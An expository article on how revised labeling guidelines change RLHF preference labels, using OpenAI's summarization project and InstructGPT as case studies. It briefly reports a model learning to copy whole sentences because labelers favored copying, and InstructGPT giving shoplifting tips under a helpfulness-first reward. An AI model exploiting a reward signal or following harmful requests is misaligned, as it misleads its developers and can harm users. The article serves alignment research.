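# Consistency of preference labels gathered under successive guideline versions

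## What a preference label records, and what a revised guideline changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' output. Developers use it for qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tact. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a second model to them, and finally adjust the first model so that its responses score well on the second.

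A preference label, also called a comparison, records a prompt, two responses to it, and which response a labeler chose as better. A labeler is a person who makes these choices by following written instructions called labeling guidelines. The guidelines can be long, with many priorities and corner cases, and developers often revise them while still collecting labels. A comparison's guideline version is the exact text in force when the labeler made it. A dataset built over several months may contain labels from several versions, and whoever trains on it has to decide whether the old labels are still evidence of what the developer now wants. Developers have published little about these revisions, so some of the evidence here comes from related work, especially on labeling hate speech.

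### From comparisons to scores

The model that developers fit to the comparisons is a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. Labelers supply no scores, only choices, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

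P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of +1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of −1.39 gives 20%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because the gaps would stay the same.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes the ranking loss,

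loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and lowers the average over the dataset. If the chosen response already leads by 1.39 the loss is 0.22; if it trails by 1.39 the loss is 1.61, and training pushes harder to correct the order.

This formula uses only the prompt, the two responses and the winner, not the guideline. Labelers sometimes grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, as in some early projects that Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, but developers reduce the grade to a winner and a loser before training. Often nobody could add the guideline afterwards, because labelers in common approaches to annotation don't record which guidelines they relied on for each item, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024).

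### The question behind the label

Suppose a user asks how to remove a stripped screw from a door hinge. Response A explains five methods in 400 words and lists the tools for each. Response B recommends, in two sentences, pressing a wide rubber band between the screwdriver and the screw. Under the guideline "Choose the response that would help the user more," most labelers choose A. The developer then decides that the assistant's responses are too long and adds a clause: "If both responses solve the problem, choose the shorter one." Most labelers now choose B, although neither the responses nor the labelers' opinions of them have changed. Both labels are correct under the guidelines used to collect them, but a dataset that combines them looks as if the labelers disagreed.

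How much an old label is worth after a guideline is revised depends on why the developer asked people for labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give independent evidence about some fact, or hold a share of authority over the system as representatives of the public. If labelers only extend the designers' judgment, designers who change their minds have no reason to keep the old answers. But if labelers represent the public, their earlier choices are still opinions of the public, though on a question the developer has since withdrawn.

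Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question changes the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), by Christoph Kern and colleagues, gives the standard example: people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of whole guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had each group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, another received detailed guidelines, and a control group received only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when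 everyone agrees. It was 0.20 for personal feeling, 0.78 for the detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

The groups labeled the same posts and were randomly assigned their instructions, so the differences between them come from the instructions. However, these are hate-speech labels, not preference labels, and agreement within a group does not measure how many posts would change their majority label between groups. People in the control group saw a brief definition and still applied their own views, so revising a guideline by a sentence or two may not change how people label.

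### Four sources of change between batches

Developers collect comparisons in batches, which are sets sent to labelers and returned together, for example in one week. Two batches can differ in their guideline text, but also in the labelers and their habits, the responses, and the interface or rating scale.

Labelers sometimes change their choices even when the guideline stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers left those comparisons out of their model tests. The sample is small, but any measurement of a guideline's effect has to allow for such reversals. Labelers can also shift together through labeler drift, a gradual change in the criteria they apply, with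 or without a new guideline. OpenAI watched for this drift in its 2020 summarization project.

A response shift is a change in the responses being compared, usually because a newer model wrote them. It can change the effect of a clause even if the clause's wording stays the same. In the screw example, the length clause applies only "if both responses solve the problem". An early model often fails to solve it, so correctness decides most pairs. Once a better model solves it nearly every time, length usually decides instead.

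The format in which labelers answer also affects the labels. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in 58% of 500 comparisons, with "equal" counted as an answer. The format change probably explains only part of this, because people in the study often disagreed within a single format. A fourth person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit where one side had answered "equal". Smaller changes in presentation have smaller but measurable effects. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, re-analyzed 44,900 human ratings of 3,000 tweets from five versions of a labeling task. The share of tweets marked as offensive varied across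 versions with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered that share by about six points.

In commercial collection, these sources rarely change one at a time. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and Meta followed the same weekly schedule for Llama 2 in 2023. Teams use the first weeks to calibrate the task and expect to discard more of the early data than the later data. They also want comparisons of responses from their current family of models, so the responses change whenever a model is retrained. A revised guideline is therefore likely to reach labelers who have just gained experience or received new training, along with responses from a new model and perhaps a corrected form. If labelers choose the shorter response in 40% of pairs one week and 55% the next,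 any of these changes could be the cause. To isolate the guideline's effect, a team has to hold the rest fixed, which means paying for a second label on pairs that already have one.

### Clarifying a target and moving it

Some revisions make a guideline easier to apply without changing the developer's aim. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under a detailed guideline as a sign that labelers misapplied it or that it was inadequate, and they expect its writers to clarify or expand it over several rounds. Suppose a clearer definition of "solves the problem" raises the share of labelers who choose the better of two responses from 65% to 90%. The same response wins with less noise in the labels, and the Bradley-Terry score gap grows from 0.62 to 2.20. Pooling equal numbers of old and new labels would give 77.5% and a gap of 1.24, which understates the preference but keeps its direction.

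The length clause is a different kind of revision, because the response that used to win now loses. Pooling, which means training on all versions' labels together as if they followed one guideline, then mixes contradictory judgments.

Agreement statistics do not distinguish the two cases, since labelers can agree as well on a new target as on an old one. Reiter and colleagues found a similar gap between repeatability and stability when they used language models as labelers. With the definitions held constant, repeated runs of the same task design agreed with a median κ of 0.91, compared with 0.76 between different designs.

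The person who writes a revision can't always tell whether it clarifies the target or changes it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each labeler can be consistent over time, so repeating the same question would not reveal the difference. A revision that replaces "helpful" with "gives steps the user can act on" clarifies the target for the third labeler but changes it for the other two.

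Revisions also differ in how many pairs they apply to. The length clause applies to almost every pair in which one response is longer. A clause about medication doses applies to only a few topics, so old labels on cooking or spreadsheets remain valid. Narrow revisions are easy to miss in overall figures. If a clause applies to 2% of pairs and reverses the correct label for all of them, 98% of the old labels are still right, but the other 2% may be the cases for which the developer wrote the clause.

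### What a reward model learns from pooled labels

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects labelers' choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". The paper gives the date of a comparison as one example, and an unrecorded guideline version also fits the definition. The guideline version's effect on a single kind of pair, such as a long answer against a short one, can be derived from the ranking loss.

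Let w be the share of labels from the old guideline, p_old the probability that labelers choose A under it, and p_new the same probability under the new guideline. In the pooled data A wins with probability

p = w · p_old + (1 − w) · p_new.

If the reward model puts A ahead of B by a gap d, its average loss on these pairs is

L(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The derivative of L with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is smallest where σ(d) = p. The fitted preference probability is therefore the average of the versions' probabilities, weighted by each version's share of the data.

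In a dataset where 70% of the labels are old and 30% are new, labelers might choose A, the long answer, 80% of the time under the old guideline and 20% of the time under the new one. The pooled rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the gap is log(0.62 / 0.38) = +0.49. The new guideline alone would give log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. The reward model therefore still prefers A, though less strongly than before, and its 62% doesn't describe labelers under either version. A single guideline and a group of mildly undecided labelers would produce the same 62%. With these probabilities, the preference reverses only once new labels make up more than half of the data.

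The later training step can magnify the error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of that step as a response's original probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. With β = 5, a gap of +0.49 makes A nearly twelve times as likely relative to B as it was before training, whereas a gap of −1.39 would have made it about a thousand times less likely.

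With many responses, the fitted probabilities no longer have to match the real ones for every pair. Halpern and colleagues show that, for each response, the two still match on average across the responses it is compared with. The reward model therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, which is known in voting theory as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a score that can vary freely for each response.

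Real reward models compute scores from text, which weakens the assumption that they cannot distinguish the guideline versions. If the new batch covers other topics, or a newer model with a recognizable style wrote its responses, the text partly indicates the version. The weight w then becomes the share of old labels among pairs the model treats as similar, rather than one number for the whole dataset. Where nine out of ten similar pairs have new labels, the pooled rate in the example falls to 26% and the gap to −1.05, close to the new guideline's answer, while the old preference survives elsewhere.

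An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues probably shows both effects. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which labelers chose the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other. Labelers applied the two criteria to different conversations, so the dataset combines two criteria rather than successive versions of one guideline. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. On ordinary requests, the helpfulness model agreed with labelers' choices 72.6% of the time, the harmlessness model 49.5% and the combined model 68.2%, which is nearer to the first than to the midpoint. An ordinary request is a good clue that helpfulness was the criterion. The researchers also used jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a model into a harmful answer and which set the two criteria against each other.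 On these prompts, the helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%, close to halfway between the other two.

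## OpenAI's summarization project, 2020: repeated comparisons to detect labeler drift

In 2020 OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons that labelers made in successive batches. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how the team collected the comparisons and checked for labeler drift. It reports changes between batches in the labelers, their experience, the quality checks and the summaries, which came from a series of newer models, but no revision of the labeling instructions. The project therefore provides evidence about monitoring labels for change, but does not measure the effect of a new guideline.

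### Why OpenAI moved to batches

In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers judged the model's latest output throughout training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that these labelers applied a different standard from the researchers. When picking the best of four summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. Labelers liked copied summaries, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to verify. The model learned to copy whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts.

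Ziegler and colleagues often discovered drops in label quality only after a training run finished, when the reward model had already learned from the bad labels. They concluded that they should collect a batch of labels and train on it before collecting the next, which would leave time to check the labels between batches.

### How labelers learned the standard

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the 2020 project and paid them by the hour, according to its blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labelers received paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the labelers who were fast enough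 and agreed with the researchers often enough.

In the main task, labelers read the two summaries before the post and wrote down how they interpreted each one, which exposed ambiguities. They then rated on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show labelers where they differed. The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons too, and used these to estimate how confident each labeler had to be for the labeler's choices to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average. They used only choices above that threshold to select among reward models.

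The written instructions contained only part of the standard. An excerpt lists six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. It gives no firm rule for trading them off, which labelers were expected to learn through "practice and feedback". Researchers could therefore change the standard through their feedback without editing the instructions, so a guideline version would identify only some of what these labelers followed. Stiennon and colleagues also say their procedures became more rigorous during the project, so early and late labelers probably received different training.

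### Why agreement rates could not settle the matter

The team measured labeling quality mainly by how often labelers and researchers chose the same summary. On pairs of summaries from one early model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. The ± values are one standard error, so the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs labeled by several people, using the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

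Averaging several labelers' judgments removes individual mistakes but not a change that the labelers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if stressful working conditions push many labelers in the same direction, more labels will not cancel the shift, and the reward model will learn it. They present this as a hypothesis to test, but the statistical point applies equally to shared training or a shared chat room.

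Agreement also depends heavily on which summaries labelers compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries sampled from the same model after reinforcement learning. The training data for the first three reward models contained no such pairs, but they made up about half of the roughly 17,600 comparisons the team added between the third and the fourth. Average agreement could have fallen in those batches because more of the pairs were hard, even if every labeler had kept the same criteria.

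The researchers' own standard could also change. They agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest pairs, but on about 95% of cases they had discussed. These discussions may settle questions that the instructions leave open. If the researchers then pass their conclusions to labelers, agreement stays high while later labels follow a different standard from earlier ones.

### The anchor comparisons

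To track labeler drift separately, the team repeated one kind of comparison in most batches while everything else changed. Each of these comparisons paired a reference summary, written by the Reddit poster, with a summary from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate reference summaries. The team used these anchor comparisons to check whether how often labelers preferred one source to the other changed from batch to batch.

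Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons to expect drift. They kept hiring new labelers, and existing labelers gained experience. Either change could lower agreement with researchers or make some models' summaries more popular over time. They reported that the anchor rate "stayed relatively constant, within noise". They did not publish the rate or the number of anchors in each batch, or describe a rule for handling a batch whose rate had changed.

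The anchor itself may also have changed during the project, which had four generations of supervised baseline. The paper does not specify which generation supplied the anchors in each batch. The training data for the final reward model included 5,404 comparisons of reference summaries with the first generation's output, 12,779 with the second's, 438 with the third's and 1,335 with the fourth's (counting only the smaller model where a generation came in two sizes). If the team replaced the anchor model whenever it trained a better one, the preference rate could change without any labeler drift, and each series would have to restart with the new anchor.

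### How many anchors a batch needs

Whether "within noise" is reassuring depends on how much noise there was. Suppose labelers prefer the reference summary in 70% of anchor comparisons in one batch, and a change in their criteria lowers the true rate to 65% in the next. For two batches with equal numbers of independent anchors, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

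where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. With 0.70 and 0.65, the result is 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 anchors per batch. A team that already knows the old rate almost exactly, from many earlier batches, needs only about 680 in the new one.

The number of anchors needed grows quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 anchors per batch, while detecting a fall to 68% takes about 8,400. With 300 anchors per batch, the team would notice the five-point fall only about a quarter of the time. The 12,779 comparisons with the second baseline would have been enough for nine batches that could each detect a five-point change, but the 1,335 with the fourth were slightly too few for one.

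A check that repeats too few items can miss a large shift in labeling. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, one annotator labeled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, on a different day, with a flat rate within each batch. The researchers had hidden 80 repeated items among the rest. The annotator changed only two of them to "annoying" and none away from it, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.5), so the repeats could neither confirm nor rule out a shift in the annotator's labeling.

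The formula also treats every choice as independent, but one labeler's choices resemble each other, so 1,370 anchors from ten people contain less information than the same number from eighty. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A team that tests 20 batches at the 5% level should expect one even if nothing changes, and continuous testing raises the risk much further. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied the same problem for language models that score other models' output. A standard test, rerun after each new score, gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li used a test that stays valid however often a team checks the results.

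### What a steady rate can hide

An anchor rate is an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half of the anchor pairs differ mainly in accuracy, and the reference summary wins 80% of those, while the other half differ mainly in coverage, and it wins 60% of those. The overall rate is 70%. If labelers then become stricter about accuracy and more attracted to extra detail, the two rates could move to 90% and 50%, and the overall rate would still be 70%. Splitting the anchors by type would show both changes, but each group would need enough anchors for its own test.

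Changes in individual labelers can cancel out in the same way. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows annotators who each labeled 200 images in a session that included ten attention checks. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered, but passed eight of the ten checks. The images have correct answers, so these are changes in reliability rather than taste, but a batch average would hide either kind of change if other labelers were changing in the opposite direction at the same time.

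Labelers can also change their criteria on pairs that the anchors don't resemble. The anchors compared a supervised baseline's summary with a reference summary, and Stiennon and colleagues report that comparisons of this kind were the easiest in the project. A modest change in criteria rarely alters the choice when one summary is clearly better, but it matters more when the two are close in quality, as in the pairs from a single model that made up much of the later data.

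Length is a plausible example. The baselines learned to imitate reference summaries, while the models trained by reinforcement learning tended to write close to the 48-token limit (a token is a word or part of one). If labelers came to prefer shorter summaries, the anchor results might hardly change, but the longer summaries would start losing to the references. Li's experiments include a similar failure, although the output quality changed there, not the judge. When quality fell mildly in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any budget tested, while separate monitors for each topic did.

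### What a moving rate cannot explain

If the anchor rate moves, a team can easily check some possible causes. It can recalculate the rate using only the labelers who worked on both batches. If the rate no longer moves, the new recruits are the likely cause. The team can also compare the labelers' choices on the anchors with the researchers' own. Agreement will fall if the labelers have moved away from the researchers, but hold if both groups have adopted a new standard.

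Neither check isolates the effect of a guideline's wording. In Li's system, a language model acts as judge and repeatedly rescores a fixed set of items with permanent human scores, so the gap between its scores and the human ones can change only if the judge changes. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li kept the judge but gave it a stricter scoring prompt, which is the closer parallel to a revised guideline, the system attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Its output therefore doesn't distinguish a new judge from new instructions. For human labelers, separating a change in labelers from a change in instructions requires double labeling, as in the HelpSteer2 project of 2024.

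### Training on everything

The OpenAI team trained each reward model on all the labels collected by then. The totals below are sums of the counts that Stiennon and colleagues list for each model.

| Reward model | Comparisons in training data | Share already used for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 100% |
| Second | 41,914 | 26% |
| Third | 47,145 | 23% |
| Fourth (final) | 64,709 | 17% |

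A sixth of the final training data therefore dated from the start of the project, before the team finished tightening its procedures. If the labeling standard had changed after the first reward model, pooling the data would have meant training the last reward model partly on labels made under the old standard.

The team also tried filtering the training labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including. Excluding labelers who had low agreement with the researchers did not help either. This is good evidence for keeping noisy labels, because a labeler who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still picks the researchers' preferred summary more often than not.

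It is much weaker evidence for keeping labels made under an older standard, because the reported filters removed labels by confidence and by labeler, not by batch. If a revision reverses the preferred answer, as the length clause did in the screw example, old labels that matched the new standard 20% of the time would be less accurate than random labels on the affected pairs. High confidence would not make them more reliable under the new standard, since the labelers may have applied the old rule perfectly.

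Stiennon and colleagues measured validation accuracy on labels from the same project. After the labeling standard changes, a model scores higher for reproducing old preferences if the validation set mixes old and new labels, so removing the old training data can appear harmful even when it helps. A fair test would use only comparisons made under the current guideline.

Dropping the first 10,790 comparisons would probably have lowered validation accuracy only slightly. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. On that trend, dropping those comparisons would have lowered it by about 0.3%, assuming they were as useful as the rest. The old labels would not have to be very misleading for dropping them to be worthwhile.

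### What the batch field records

OpenAI published the comparisons along with its code. The repository's README, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), shows an example record. It contains the post, both summaries, the model or person that produced each, the labeler's notes and choice, a code for the labeler, a confidence value, and a "batch" field set to "batch9".

According to the README, batches 3 to 10 contain the training data for "sup4", and later batches are mainly for evaluation. In the paper, however, sup4 is a supervised baseline trained on reference summaries, not comparisons. The README's "sup4" probably refers to rm4, the final reward model. The example from batch 9 supports this reading, since one of its summaries came from a model trained against the third reward model. The README also gives 64,832 comparisons, while Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in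 *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, count 92,858 in the published training portion, and this difference is unexplained.

An outsider can use the batch and labeler fields to repeat the drift check that the paper only summarizes. They can select the comparisons between reference summaries and one baseline, calculate the preference rate in each batch, count the anchors behind each rate, and see whether the same labelers' choices changed. They can also train a reward model on some batches and test it on others.

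Huang and colleagues did something similar when they reproduced the project. Their largest reward model correctly predicted between 63.4% and 77.1% of labelers' choices, depending on the batch. Accuracy did not decline steadily in later batches, as it might have if labelers had gradually abandoned the criteria in the training data. But the summaries varied too much for a firm conclusion. The training data contained 47 pairings of summary sources and the validation data contained 241, so a low score may only mean that a batch contained difficult pairs.

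The record does not include the labeling instructions, a version tag or a date. Its fields also vary. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* reproduces a batch 4 record that has no confidence value. An outsider who finds a jump between two batches cannot tell from the data whether the instructions changed at that point.

Without the labeling instructions, researchers can also misread individual labels. Huang and colleagues treated a confidence value of 1 as very low confidence and were surprised that their largest model predicted those choices 79.5% of the time, above the 76.5% for a value of 9. Accuracy was lowest near the middle of the scale, at 58.9% for a value of 4 and 58.1% for a value of 6. Judging by the 9-point scale in the original paper, 1 probably meant strong confidence in one summary and 9 strong confidence in the other, which would explain the pattern.

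## InstructGPT, 2022: training and evaluation labels with opposite priorities

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports in an appendix that labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models. This is a documented guideline change in preference data, although the responses also changed between the two stages.

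### Rankings from 40 contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It screened them for, among other things, agreement with researchers' rankings and skill at spotting sensitive content. Most prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model, and labelers wrote the rest. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, and for each, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. Every pair in a ranking became a comparison, so a prompt with K responses gave K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or between 6 and 36, minus any ties.

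When labelers rank responses, one changed judgment affects several comparisons. If a new clause leads a labeler to move one of K responses from first place to last and leave the others in order, that single decision reverses K − 1 pairs. That is three of the six pairs for four responses, or eight of the 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training. A team estimating how much of its data a revision affects should count rankings as well as pairs.

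The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. Held-out labelers, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. They presumably worked under the evaluation instructions. The paper doesn't specify which labels the 72.6% figure covers, so the gap could come from differences in the labelers, the instructions or the responses they labeled.

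### Instructions that kept changing

Besides the reversal, the instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as the team gave feedback, changed the extra questions it asked about each item, and came to understand better what it wanted to measure. The team also corrected confusing or inconsistent passages. Some of these edits probably only clarified the existing criteria, but a new understanding of what to measure can change the criteria. The paper doesn't give the dates or number of versions, and the training comparisons may combine labels collected under several of them.

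Outsiders cannot compare the wording of the training and evaluation instructions. The excerpt in the paper and the longer document linked from OpenAI's code repository both come from the final evaluations. The paper describes the order of priorities used in training only briefly.

This also makes it hard to tell which standard a later project has borrowed. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) drew partly on the public InstructGPT guidelines but asked labelers only which response was more helpful, meaning the one they personally found more useful. It omits the guidelines' priorities, and in that respect is closer to the priorities used for InstructGPT's training labels.

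### The final rule, applied to one pair

Under the final instructions, labelers should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless response to the more helpful one. They should choose the more helpful response only if all three of these conditions hold:

- it is much more helpful than the other;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

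Suppose a user writes, "My landlord is keeping my $900 deposit because the paint is old. Write a letter to get it back." Response A is a firm letter, ready to send, that cites a law requiring landlords to return deposits within 14 days. No such law exists where the user lives. Response B is a plain four-sentence letter with a blank for the legal deadline, which the user has to look up.

A labeler who puts helpfulness first would probably choose A, because it completes more of the task. Under the final rule, A may meet the first condition, but it fails the other two because an invented law is a serious falsehood and the user wants legal help. The labeler should therefore choose B, so the label flips, as in the screw example.

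Many pairs would get the same label under both orders of priority. If the user wants a toast for a retirement party, a funny toast that gets the year of a song wrong can meet all three conditions for the exception when compared with a dull but accurate one, so it wins under both orders. The reversal changes the label only when the more helpful response is also less truthful or more harmful and the exception does not apply.

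The preferred response might not change for every labeler. Some would count the invented law against A's helpfulness, since it could embarrass the user in a dispute. Without the training instructions, we cannot tell whether OpenAI wanted labelers to reason this way.

### Optimizing for one standard and testing by another

OpenAI trained the reward model on labels that put helpfulness first, then used it to train InstructGPT. On conflicts like the deposit letter, this training favors A, while the final evaluation favors B. Better optimization can therefore make the model score worse on these pairs in the final evaluation.

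In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT offered tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The researchers attribute such answers to the priority on helpfulness in their training data. They also say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is their tendency to follow instructions even when this could cause harm.

Testing the reward model on held-out training labels could not have revealed the mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% ± 0.4% of choices by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% ± 0.9% of choices by the held-out group. This is good evidence that the reward model had not merely learned the habits of particular labelers. But all five groups had produced training data, so their labels reflected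 the same order of priorities.

A simple calculation shows how much the test could miss. Let a be the reward model's accuracy on training labels, and f the share of pairs whose label would flip under the evaluation instructions. If the model makes errors equally often on both kinds of pair, its accuracy under the evaluation instructions is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

With a = 72.4%, flipping 5% of the labels lowers accuracy to 70.2%, and flipping 10% lowers it to 67.9%. On the flipped pairs alone, accuracy is 27.6%, because the model is now wrong wherever it used to be right. A validation set with the old labels still gives 72.4%, however many labels are flipped. The 2.8-point drop between groups of labelers is about what flipping 6% of the labels would cause, but the paper gives no estimate of f.

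The final evaluations produced judgments under the new order of priorities, but the paper does not report how well the reward model predicted them.

The contractors who made the training comparisons also did the main evaluations. Some may have kept putting helpfulness first after months of doing so, which would make the finished models look better by the new standard than they were. The held-out labelers provide a partial check because they hadn't formed this habit. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers, so the habit probably doesn't explain the overall result. It could still have affected the much smaller set of pairs where the priorities conflict.

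### Missing annotation fields

Besides ranking responses, labelers filled in annotation fields, which are short questions about a prompt or response. These fields changed during the project, so "not every prompt was annotated for every field". The paper reports how often labelers marked each property of a prompt:

| Field | Reward-model training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 7.9% | no figure |
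| Intent unclear | no figure | 7.9% |
| Sensitive content | 6.9% | no figure |
| Requests advice | no figure | 3.9% |
| Requests moral judgment | 1.1% | 0.8% |

"Ambiguous" and "intent unclear" may not mean the same thing, even though both figures are 7.9%, because a prompt can have a clear purpose and still contain an ambiguous word. Without prompts that carry both fields, an analyst cannot tell whether labelers used them in the same way. A blank does not necessarily mean "no", because the labeler may never have seen the question.

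Missing fields make it harder to find the old labels that a revision affects. The final rule treats medical and legal advice as high-stakes, so prompts that request advice are a sensible place to look for labels that would reverse. The team recorded whether test prompts requested advice, but the paper gives no figure for this in the training data. Someone would have to mark the training prompts before comparing the two sets.

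Labelers also originally marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether a response denigrated a protected class, contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. We can't tell from an old "yes" which of the new questions would also get a "yes", and the new questions may not cover every harm the old labelers had in mind.

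If the team had recorded the same fields for every response throughout, it could have searched for comparisons in which the winner contained made-up information or harmful advice and the loser did not. These comparisons would be the most likely to flip, and labelers could have reviewed them first. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the team had few second opinions to use instead.

### Truthfulness improved anyway

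Although its training labels ranked helpfulness above truthfulness, InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on several measures. Closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, require the response to use only information from the prompt. On these tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Human ratings also showed small but significant gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

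The likely reason is that the two priorities usually lead to the same label. A summary with invented details is both less truthful and less useful, so labelers reject it whichever priority comes first. The 21% figure shows that training for helpfulness can reduce falsehoods, but the order of priorities may still have made a difference.

GPT-3 is also a weak baseline here, because OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions. A closer baseline is the supervised model, which learned from labelers' example responses but not from their comparisons. The paper's chart shows that this model made up information less often than the models trained further on comparisons. That is consistent with a reward model that sometimes favored helpfulness over truth, but reinforcement learning changes many things about a model's responses, so the priority order may not be the cause.

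There is less evidence on harmlessness. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3, but the advantage disappeared without that prompt. On customers' prompts, sexual content, violence and abuse were too rare for the team to find significant differences between the models. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% ± 3% of the time, but a model could reach that figure even if labelers preferred the other response in most of the few pairs where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

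The researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty, and suspect that this taught the reward model to favor hedging. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately.

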